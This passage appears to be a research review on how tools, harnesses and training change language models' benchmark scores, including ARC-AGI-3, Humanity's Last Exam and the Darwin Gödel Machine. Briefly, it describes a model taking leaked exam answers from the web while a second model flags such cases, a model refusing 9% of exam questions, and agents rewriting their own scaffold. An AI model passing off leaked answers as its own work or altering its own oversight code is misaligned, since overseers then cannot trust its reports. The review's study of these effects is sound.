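One of the losses was a question about a geological map. Without tools, the model connected a large area labeled "Ironstone mined" with longwall extraction, a mining method, and answered correctly. With tools, it ran five searches and reasoned indirectly that fireclay occurs together with coal, which is commonly mined by the longwall method. This reasoning led to a wrong answer, although the map still showed the evidence for the right one.

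When it had tools, the model also wrote 60% to 90% fewer reasoning tokens in each turn that contained reasoning, depending on the benchmark. Total reasoning per question fell on five of the six benchmarks. This may explain some of the errors, but Pan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Some right answers would turn wrong if the model answered again without tools, so the tools didn't necessarily cause all of the 9.7%. One of Pan and colleagues' tests, on earth science questions, gives a hint. The model wrote two full solutions and then combined them into one answer. When one solution used tools and the other didn't, 69.4% of the answers were correct, compared with 68.9% when both used tools. For another model, Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 68.9% and 67.1%. If the tool-free solutions contain something that the others lack, it made only a small difference here.

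Without new information, the model could recover much of what it had lost. Pan and colleagues added an option that let the model pause when it chose to, look at the image again and reconsider its evidence without using outside tools. Overall accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.7%, so reconsidering added about twice as much as the tools had. On the geology question, the model used this option after three searches, returned to the map and gave the right answer.

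### When calling a tool pays off

The same calculation can describe the gains and losses in all of these experiments. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without tools. Let *g* be the share of its wrong answers that become right with tools, and *h* the share of its right answers that become wrong. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a) · g − a · h

The published results give these values:

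| System and questions | Right without tools (a) | Wrong answers fixed (g) | Right answers lost (h) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school arithmetic | 85% | 32% | 45% | −33.4 |
| DeepEyesV2, 15 image benchmarks | 62% | 24% | 15% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, six image benchmarks | 58% | about 28% | about 17% | +2.3 |
| Thyme, 123 mathematics questions with a call | 35% | 34% | 9% | +18.7 |

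The tools fixed a similar share of wrong answers in all four rows, between about a quarter and a third. The results differ mainly because the models started with different numbers of right answers and lost different shares of them when using the tools. Qwen3-4B solved 85% of its problems without the calculator, so its score would fall if the calculator spoiled more than about one in 18 of those right answers, and it spoiled almost half.

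A model that called a tool only on questions it would otherwise get wrong would avoid these losses. Its gain would be (1 − a) · g, or about 12 points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 9 for DeepEyesV2 and 5 for Qwen3-4B. These figures are somewhat too high, because they include lucky changes as corrections and no model can predict exactly which questions it will get wrong. Even so, a system can gain a lot by choosing better when to use the tools it already has.

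Models are often bad at deciding when to use a tool. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, which attributes unnecessary calls to models misjudging which questions they can answer without tools, and to training that often rewards only the final answer. An unnecessary call doesn't lower the reward if the answer is still correct, so training doesn't discourage it. That would explain how a system could end up calling a tool on practically every question, as DeepEyesV2 does.

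A model may contain better information about its own limits than its behavior suggests. Pan and colleagues also describe MeCo, a 2025 method that decides when to call a tool from signals in the model's internal representations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a question. If these signals are reliable, a scaffold could use them to prevent some unnecessary calls, even if the model doesn't act on them. Further training can also reduce the losses, as a later section explains.

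A tool therefore helps most when it supplies something the model lacks and the model can detect when it needs the tool. That ability matters less when the model almost always fails without the tool, because it then has hardly any right answers to lose. On Koplow and colleagues' deepest puzzles, for example, a model could call the interpreter every time and lose almost no right answers. On questions a model can often answer by itself, it also has to detect when not to use the tool.

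## Frontier benchmark scores with and without tools

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, and the model often had tools when it earned them. If a new model with a search engine beats an old one without, the two scores don't reveal how much of the gain came from the new weights. That takes four scores, one for each model with and without the tools:

| | Without tools | With tools |
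|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | A | B |
| Stronger model | C | D |

The model effect is C − A, the improvement when neither model has tools. The tool effect is B − A, the amount that tools add to the weaker model. These two don't always add up to the total gain, D − A. The remainder is the interaction:

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

A positive interaction means the stronger model gains more from the tools, which would fit Educated Guesswork's claim that smarter models get more out of them. If the interaction is negative, the stronger model gains less, perhaps because it can already answer the questions that the tools used to help with.

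### Four scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that specialists in hundreds of fields wrote to be very hard for language models. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields. Anthropic's scores for two models from 2026 fill in the table (in percent):

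| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 | +7.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | +7.9 |
| Difference between models | +9.9 | +10.0 | +0.1 |

Mythos Preview with tools scores 17.8 points higher than Opus 4.7 without them. The change of model accounts for 9.9 of those points, the tools for 7.8 and the interaction between the two for 0.1.

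The scores for Mythos Preview come from the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarizes Anthropic's tests. For Opus 4.7, There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 46.9%, and All Things How gives 54.7% at maximum reasoning effort. Neither page indicates whether the model had tools. All Things How also gives 48.4% at medium effort, and a company would be very unlikely to use an even lower setting for its headline score, so 46.9% is almost certainly the result without tools.

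In these figures, the gain from tools is about the same for the weaker model and the stronger one. Two models can't establish a trend, though, and the table doesn't show change over time, because Mythos Preview already existed when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. With 2,500 questions, each score could also be off by about two points by chance, and the difference between the two models' gains, which is calculated from four scores, could be off by three or four.

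Some of the 7.9-point "tool effect" may come from the extra tokens Mythos Preview could use for reasoning, rather than from the tools themselves. In the run with tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code, but it could also work through up to 3 million tokens, with software condensing the context every 50,000.

Reasoning effort matters at least as much as tools on this exam. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 scored from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at the second-highest setting, a range of 12.4 points. The model probably had tools in all of these runs. If so, it scored lower with tools at low effort than it did without tools in the headline result. A comparison that changes both tools and effort can therefore make tools appear to raise or lower the score, depending on the effort settings.

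Later Claude models have hardly raised the score with tools. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces figures that OpenAI published in September 2026, with 63.6% for Claude Opus 5, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Safety filters may be part of the reason. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53% in a run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap between 53% and 63.8% doesn't measure the gain from tools, because the two tests had different setups and may have treated refusals differently.

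### How a score near 100% distorts the comparison

A model that scores 95% without tools can't gain more than 5 points from them. Suppose tools raise an older model from 60% to 80% and a newer one from 95% to 99%. The newer model gains fewer points, 4 rather than 20 (an interaction of −16), but tools eliminate a larger share of its errors, four fifths rather than half.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are still far enough below 100% that the choice of measure matters less. Tools removed 14.7% of Opus 4.7's mistakes and 18.3% of Mythos Preview's, so by this measure the stronger model gained slightly more. The difference is too small to settle the question. Once a model scores 100% without tools, the benchmark can't measure the effect of tools.

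### When the answers are online

The exam's creators chose questions that "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval," as quoted in Live Science. But the questions are now well known and discussed online, so a model with a search engine may find a page that answers the exact question it is working on. It then gets the point without solving the problem, and the point counts toward the tool effect.

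For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam in both the search engine and the tool that opens pages. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged any in which Mythos Preview seemed to have taken an answer from such a page. Anthropic marked confirmed cases incorrect. It still takes similar precautions, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the blocklist as an appendix.

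Even with these precautions, the score can be too high if leaked answers get past both the blocklist and the reviewer. It can also be too low, since every confirmed case is marked wrong and the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. The most direct way to measure leakage would be to run the same model with and without the blocklist and compare the scores.

The 7.9-point gain with tools is about 200 questions. For leakage to explain all of it, Mythos Preview would have had to find leaked answers to that many questions it would otherwise have missed, all on pages that Anthropic hadn't blocked and without the reviewer catching it. That seems unlikely, but leakage on a few dozen questions would account for a point or two.

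Leaked answers can also raise the score without tools. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on public web pages, and the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, long after the exam appeared. If some of those pages contained answers, the model may have learned them during training. The benefit of tools would then look too small, because the model would already know answers it could otherwise have found only by searching.

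### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model can change its score a lot, even when the model can't search or run code. The clearest recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

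ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter harness, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 35.9 points.

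In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays and loses the rest of its reasoning. Astra wrote these notes in a shorthand of its own, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

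The adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and doesn't run code or look anything up. Astra could work out almost all of these games with its own weights, as long as the surrounding software didn't discard its reasoning. But the Standard harness doesn't measure the weights alone either, because it also determines what the model can remember.

With the adapter, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster on games it solved at the same effort setting in both harnesses. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the one that scored 62.7%.

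ARC Prize's results don't show how much each of the adapter's two features contributed. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. Much of the adapter's benefit may therefore come from compaction, or from some other difference in how it handles the conversation.

The low score at low effort in the Standard harness is also odd, since the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. Reading the notes from both settings would be one way to check this guess.

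The adapter column also shows the distortion near 100%. Raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter. The model had only 3.3 points left to gain with the adapter, so the smaller increase doesn't show that reasoning matters less there.

### What ARC Prize and OpenAI concluded

OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness held its models back. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so badly. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

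On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning and used compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions it had not been trained for. Bigio and Sanders conclude that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation and recommend testing models with the settings that real products use.

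ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons between companies are fair, The Decoder reported. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of score. In its view, one shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

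Both positions are reasonable. A person playing these games remembers their own earlier thoughts, so the adapter is closer to the human test in that respect. But deciding what to write down is also a skill, which the Standard harness tests. The adapter score is more informative for someone choosing a model to use, because the product will have those features too.

OpenAI and ARC Prize also differ in how much they conclude from the high score. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, but says it is not claiming that the model is a general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems.

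### Comparing Astra with earlier models

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW itself had published the same comparison without a warning. The two scores differ by 92.1 points. The models are 54.9 points apart when both use the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 points come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting.

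So the new model made a larger difference than the harness, though both differences were large. Other scores from before the adapter are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize only had time to test Opus 5 at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, although "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for both companies.

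OpenAI's July experiment allows a rough version of the four-score table, with both models at maximum effort:

| Model and games | Reasoning discarded, % | Reasoning preserved, with compaction, % | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 | +25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7 | 98.6 | +35.9 |

The rows use different games, and OpenAI built its own harness for the first, so the difference between the gains is only approximate. An exact difference still wouldn't settle whether better models benefit more, because the answer depends on how the gain is measured. Astra gained more points, but its score rose by about 60%, nearly the most it could have risen, while Sol's almost tripled. Astra also covered 96% of the distance from its starting score to 100%, compared with 29% for Sol.

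Several models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100.00%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with the adapter rather than the 62.7%, so the newer scores can't safely be compared with results from the Standard harness. Now that a model has scored 100%, the benchmark also can't show whether a later model or harness is better.

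Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The lower score may understate what the model can do, unless it already had a harness that preserved its reasoning, in which case the harness wasn't enough for it to catch up with larger models.

### The same games with a code interpreter

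ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that does let the model run code. For each game, Astra wrote its own tools, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a plan. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

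ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the people in its tests had no interpreter or scratch pad. Running code may help weaker models more, since they have more room to improve. ARC Prize (2026) announced that a small open-source model from Tufa Labs won first place in a mid-2026 contest for open-source ARC-AGI-3 solutions by writing and running Python as it played. Measuring the interpreter's contribution would also require the same model's score without it.

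A harness and an interpreter can both contribute to the same score. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports results on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about real PDF documents. Fable 5 passed 29.8%, compared with 24.9% for the previous best model, GPT-5.5. Its score was 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. If all these scores follow the same grading standard, changing the harness added about 43 points and Python another 15, compared with 5 from changing the model.

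### Pricing a tool in training compute

A gain of 8 points on an exam and a gain of 36 on a set of games have no common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, to get the same improvement without the tool. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C and S_tool(C) is its score with the tool, the gain is the number g for which

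S(g · C) = S_tool(C)

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much more training compute a model would need to match the gains from tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding and other techniques that developers apply after the main training. For example, if a tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with five times the compute scores 50% without it, the tool is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

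Those figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. The calculation requires the curve S(C), which has to come from a series of models that differ only in training compute. On this exam, Opus 4.7 with tools scored within about 2 points of Mythos Preview without them, so tools closed roughly four fifths of the gap between the two models. Converting that into a compute factor would require knowing how much compute went into each model. The models would also need to have the same data and training method, which they probably don't.

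For some tasks, the compute-equivalent gain has no sensible value. No amount of extra training gives a model facts that didn't exist when the training ended, so the gain from a search engine that supplies them would be infinite. The gain is also hard to estimate when scores are near 100%, because a large increase in compute may barely change them.

The biggest obstacle is that developers now train their models to use tools. In 2023, researchers could often add a tool to a model trained without one, so S(C) was the model's ordinary score. A current model may rely on the interpreter it trained with and do worse without it, or it may have learned skills from that training that it can still use without the tool. In either case, its score without tools doesn't show how a model trained without them would score.

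## What stays in the model when the tool is taken away

If a model keeps part of its gain after losing the tool it trained with, it has internalized that part. Testing whether the tool was responsible requires a control, because practice on thousands of problems can improve a model whether or not it has tools. Three scores matter, all measured without tools:

- N, the score of the original model
- T, the score after training with a tool
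- C, the score after equivalent training without the tool

T − N measures the model's total gain, including the effect of ordinary practice. T − C measures the effect of having the tool during training. A model can improve on its old score (T − N above zero) and still do worse than if it had trained without the tool (T − C below zero).

### Learning to use Python and forgetting how to do without it

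In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, to use Python on competition mathematics. Both models already reasoned at length in text.

Before the training, offering the models Python lowered their scores. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems, the 30B model fell from 66.0% to 58.0% and the 4B model from 54.3% to 50.3%. They made almost no calls, so the tool-use protocol itself caused nearly all of the loss. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which isn't trained to reason at length, lost even more, falling from 51.3% to 39.5%. That counts against Cheng and colleagues' view that the drop is a weakness of models with such training.

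The Qwen3 models were first trained to reproduce solutions that GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, had produced using Python. The researchers favored problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with Python than without. They chose it over an equally accurate teacher because it wrote many short programs, which a small model can copy more reliably than a few long ones.

After imitating only tool-using solutions, the 4B model scored 53.5% on BeyondAIME with Python and 34.1% without it. The original model had scored 54.3% in plain text, so the 19-point gap on these problems came from damage to the model's text reasoning. Testing only the trained model would make that gap look like an improvement from Python.

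One of the trained model's answers shows what went wrong. The problem was to find the smallest positive whole number that is not a sum of 7,263 terms, where each term is a power of 2 with a plus or minus sign. Although the model had no interpreter, it wrote a program for the case of four terms and made up the output. According to this output, four terms cannot add up to 31, but 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. The model inferred a false rule from this, took more invented outputs as confirmation, and then repeated almost the same line over 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens. Across the benchmark, 44% of its text-only answers reached this limit.

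Adding text-only solutions to the examples reversed most of the drop in text-only scores. The 4B model's score recovered to 49.0%, and its score with Python hardly changed.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward for correct final answers and no bonus for calling Python. Whether it worked depended on how many times the model had already gone through the examples. After one pass, the 30B model called Python often but badly, and the reinforcement learning eventually collapsed. It also collapsed after 16 passes, although that version had the higher single-attempt score before reinforcement learning began. It succeeded after eight passes. Cheng and colleagues think that a model first copies the form of tool use, then learns how to benefit from it, and finally starts copying the teacher's quirks.

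### The trained models without Python

The finished models scored as follows (in percent, averaged over repeated attempts). HMMT is a student competition, and the last two benchmarks consist of olympiad problems.

| Model and benchmark | Original, no tools | Trained, no tools | Trained, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| 4B, HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 |
| 4B, BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
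| 4B, IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 |
| 4B, APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| 30B, HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| 30B, BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| 30B, IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| 30B, APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The paper also gives averages, but they are well above the plain means of these scores, so the separate results are a safer guide.

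Without Python, the 30B model improved by 5 to 6 points on three benchmarks and hardly at all on the other two. The 4B model improved on four and lost 3.3 points on AIME 2025, equal to one problem out of 30. Most of the gain disappeared without the tool. On BeyondAIME, the 30B model gained 16.6 points with Python and kept 5.1 of them without it, or about 31%. It kept 44% of its gain on IMOAnswerBench and 4% on AIME 2025.

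The 30B model needed Python to beat much larger models working in text. With Python, it scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and it also beat both on HMMT and IMOAnswerBench. Without Python, it trailed both on all three benchmarks, by at least 7 points on HMMT. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer model of about the same size, also did at least as well in plain text on all five benchmarks.

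The training used only mathematics, but scores in other subjects rose too. The 30B model went from 44.9% to 53.0% on FrontierScience, from 71.2% to 75.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 61.5% to 73.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The 4B model's largest gain was on FrontierScience, from 27.5% to 42.0%. Only the trained models appear to have had Python in these tests. If so, the results show that the habit of using Python carries over to other subjects, but not that the weights became better at science.

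### Did Python cause the gain that remained?

Cheng and colleagues present the text-only scores as evidence that a model can learn to use tools without losing its own reasoning, and the scores support that fairly well. They don't show that using Python improved the model's own reasoning, because the study didn't include a model trained the same way without Python.

The missing control matters because every problem in the reinforcement learning stage appeared in two forms, one with Python and one in text only. The models therefore practiced plain text reasoning, and that practice could account for the whole improvement. In Li and colleagues' experiments, text-only reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of a 4B Qwen3 model by 17 points.

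The training examples are another possible cause. They came from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions does extend what a model can solve. But better data can't be the whole explanation for the Qwen3 models. In tests of the imitation stage, the 4B model trained on mixed examples still scored 5 points below its original text-only score on BeyondAIME, so it probably improved later, while learning from its own attempts.

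### A control for tools that look at images

*SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, but for questions about space in images, such as which of several teddy bears is farthest away. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images and text as input. Its tools were other neural networks that locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances, and work out which way an object or a camera is facing.

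The researchers trained the model in several ways and tested each version on 516 multiple-choice questions with six options each, where guessing would score about 17%.

| Training | Tested without tools, % | Tested with tools, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | 37.2 | 90.5 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning without tools | 51.6 | 48.1 |
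| Imitation and reinforcement learning with tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
| The same, then training on tool results written out as text | 72.7 | 91.3 |

After reinforcement learning with tools, the model scored over 90% with them but only 37.2% without them, 1.9 points above the original model. Training without tools raised the score to 52.7%, a gain of 17.4 points. T − C is therefore −15.5 points, or −11.5 when imitation came first, so training without tools improved the model's weights more. A likely reason is that a model with good tools can earn its reward by using them, so the reward doesn't require it to look more carefully itself.

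The last row shows that the model could still learn a great deal from the tools. Zhou and colleagues collected about 42,000 successful solutions in which the model had used tools. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rewrote each one as ordinary reasoning, stating the positions and distances returned by the tools as plain observations. The 8B model then learned to write this reasoning from the image alone. It also kept training on the original solutions so that it would still be able to use the tools.

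This worked because it changed what the model had to predict. In ordinary tool training, the model learns to write its own reasoning, calls and answers, but not the tool results, which are supplied as context. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on the successful solutions in this usual form, it scored 42.2% without tools. It scored 71.1% when trained only on the rewritten form, and 52.7% when trained only on the final answers.

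The model did learn to do part of the tools' work. Zhou and colleagues asked it to write the tools' outputs itself for 1,000 new examples and rated how closely its versions matched the real ones. The rating rose from 45.6 to 61.6 out of 100 over this last stage of training, so the model got better at imitating the tools but was still far from equaling them.

The uneven gains fit the data view. Without tools, the model rose from 29.3% to 73.8% on MindCube and from 13.3% to 52.3% on a test of rearranging objects, and its training data included problems from both collections. It gained only 8.1 and 6.5 points on two tests of camera movement and position from MMSI, which was not a training source. The 516-question test isn't fully independent either, since 195 of its questions use images from MindCube's test set.

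### Making the model predict what the tool would return

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tools for reading text, extracting data from charts and locating objects. They trained the model on the same data four times with tools and four times without. The version with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak, 0.76 against 0.72, but then declined while the other kept improving. The benefit of having tools during the test also shrank, from 6.4 points early in training to 3.6 at the end.

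To measure internalization, Cui and colleagues took questions that the model got wrong by itself but right with the tool's results. They counted how many of these the tool-trained version could solve without tools while the control could not. The share peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%. They conclude that ordinary training with tools produces some internalization, but that it is limited and unstable.

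Even this may be an overestimate, because the count leaves out questions that only the control solved. Suppose two equally good models each solve a random 20% of the questions. Then 16% would count as internalized (80% × 20%), although neither model is better. The overall scores also suggest little or no net gain. If the tool-trained version scored 0.76 at its best and 4 to 6 points of that depended on having the tools, it would have scored 0.70 to 0.72 without them, no better than the control.

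Cui and colleagues then made internalization an explicit goal. Their method, which gives the paper its name, has four parts:

1. The model first learns from examples both to call the tools and to predict what they return.
2. During reinforcement learning, the software around the model answers fewer and fewer tool calls, and after 500 of the 600 steps it answers none.
3. When a call goes unanswered, the model writes the result it expects and continues from there. The real tool runs out of the model's sight, and the model earns extra reward if its prediction is close.
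4. A copy of the model that can see the real results provides a further training signal, by showing how the reasoning would have continued with them.

The reward in step 3 is

R = R_answer + 0.5 · R_prediction

where R_answer depends on whether the final answer is correct and R_prediction measures how closely the predicted results match the real ones.

With this method, the share of internalized questions rose to 42%, and the overall score clearly improved, which it had not done at 14%. Averaged over three groups of benchmarks, the model scored 74.3% without tools, compared with 70.8% for the control. Penalizing tool calls instead of rewarding good predictions lowered the share to 13%, so discouraging a model from using a tool doesn't teach it to do what the tool does.

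The specialist tools supplied much of what the model learned. In another comparison, Cui and colleagues used the same specialists and examples but had the model learn only from a copy of itself that could see the extra results. That version scored 73.0%, enough to account for more than half of the improvement over the control. On the data view, both methods turn the outputs of other trained networks into training data. But the model requested many of those outputs by calling tools, so tool use helped create the data.

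### What a model can and can't take over from a tool

Cui and colleagues also tested why some tool results are easier to internalize than others. A vision model often works from a reduced version of an image, while its tools can open the original at full resolution. The researchers enlarged the reduced version and ran the tool on that instead. If the result still led to the right answer, the model had already received all the necessary information and the tool had only processed it. They call such questions computation-bound. If the answer was now wrong, the tool had depended on detail the model never received, and the question was information-bound.

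On information-bound questions, the internalized share stayed at about 2%. When the model received those images at a higher resolution, the questions became almost as easy to internalize as the others. The 2% figure has the same weakness as the earlier count, because if both versions fail nearly all of these questions, few can differ between them. The limit is still sound, since training can't teach the model to read a street number that the reduction has blurred beyond recognition.

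The benchmark results don't fully fit this explanation. Cui and colleagues expected smaller gains on tests of fine detail, but their method's largest lead over the control, 11.9 points, was on one such test, V\* Bench. Part of that lead arose because the control scored 5.2 points below the original model. But the new method also beat the original model by 6.7 points, so the model must have received enough detail to answer many of the questions.

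The same distinction applies to tools that don't involve images. A model can learn a procedure that starts from what is in its context, such as adding partial products or reading the height of a bar in a chart. It can't learn to give the current temperature of a room, because nothing in its weights or context determines the answer. The random strings in Lin and Xu's proof are an extreme example of this. A model can store fixed facts in its weights, but only if they appear in the training data, and Houliston and colleagues showed that every additional fact takes up space.

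Long calculations are harder to classify, because a model may have all the information and the method but still be unable to carry out every step, like the small models in Koplow and colleagues' puzzles. Training can increase the number of steps a model can complete, or teach it a shorter method where one exists. The model will probably still need the interpreter for problems that require a large search, where Cheng and colleagues found that Python had its clearest advantage over text reasoning.

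### Learning when a tool is needed

A model can also learn from tool use which questions it can answer without help. Unlike a fact on a web page, this depends on the model's own weights, so in principle the model already has the information. A model that learned this would avoid many of the losses described earlier, where tools turned right answers into wrong ones.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights to use Python and a search engine. To discourage unnecessary calls, which a reward for the final answer alone doesn't do, Kumar and colleagues divided each attempt into segments: writing a tool call, summarizing what came back, and giving the answer. They added a small network, called a critic, that estimates the chance V of a correct final answer at each boundary. Each segment then earns the change it brings about:

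credit = V(after) − V(before)

For the last segment, the actual result (1 or 0) takes the place of V(after).

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4. A search finds the right page and raises the estimate to 0.8, but the model leaves the crucial name out of its summary, the estimate drops to 0.3, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets +0.4, the summary −0.5 and the answer −0.3, so the good search gets credit even though the attempt failed. If the model almost certainly knows the answer already, the estimate might start at 0.95. A search can then add at most 0.05, so training does little to encourage one.

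The critic learned to distinguish questions that the original 7B model could sometimes answer without tools from questions that it never could. Given one of each, the critic gave the higher estimate to the answerable question about 93% of the time.

The model's behavior changed accordingly. The table compares the model with one trained using Search-R1 PPO, an existing method, on three sets of questions that require search. "Answerable" questions are those that the original model got right at least once in five attempts without tools.

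| 7B model | Search-R1 PPO | Segment-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool on answerable questions, % | 82.6 | 38.6 |
| Correct on answerable questions, % | 77.2 | 87.0 |
| Used a tool on the other questions, % | 95.4 | 97.8 |

The two methods also handle search results differently, so the way they assign credit can't explain the whole difference. In a more controlled test with the 3B model, Kumar and colleagues changed only how they assigned credit, judging every segment by the final result. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 48.0% to 40.9%.

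On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the trained 7B model scored 91.5%, while the original model scored 91.4% and 91.8% with two different prompts. The training therefore neither visibly harmed nor improved its arithmetic. However, the models could use a calculator in all three tests, so the scores don't measure the weights alone. Zhai and colleagues' search training similarly left their model's mathematics score unchanged.

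The facts stayed outside the model. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four searches, Kumar and colleagues replaced the basic search engine with a commercial one without changing the trained 7B model. The model's score rose from 30.4% to 45.0%.

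## Agents that improve by rewriting their own scaffold

In the systems described so far, people wrote the scaffold and the model worked inside it. But a scaffold is ordinary software, so a model that can run code can also edit its own scaffold. It can add a tool, change its instructions or reorder its steps, and then run as the new version. The simplest argument for self-improvement is that a better scaffold makes the system better at programming, which lets it write a still better scaffold. The weights stay frozen, so any gain has to come from code that people can read.

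In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal self-rewriting agent, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such a proof is almost never possible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes its own code, measures the result and keeps every version that still works.

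### One round of self-modification

The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools: a shell for running commands, and an editor that could display or overwrite only whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each with the same steps:

1. It draws a parent from an archive of all working agents so far.
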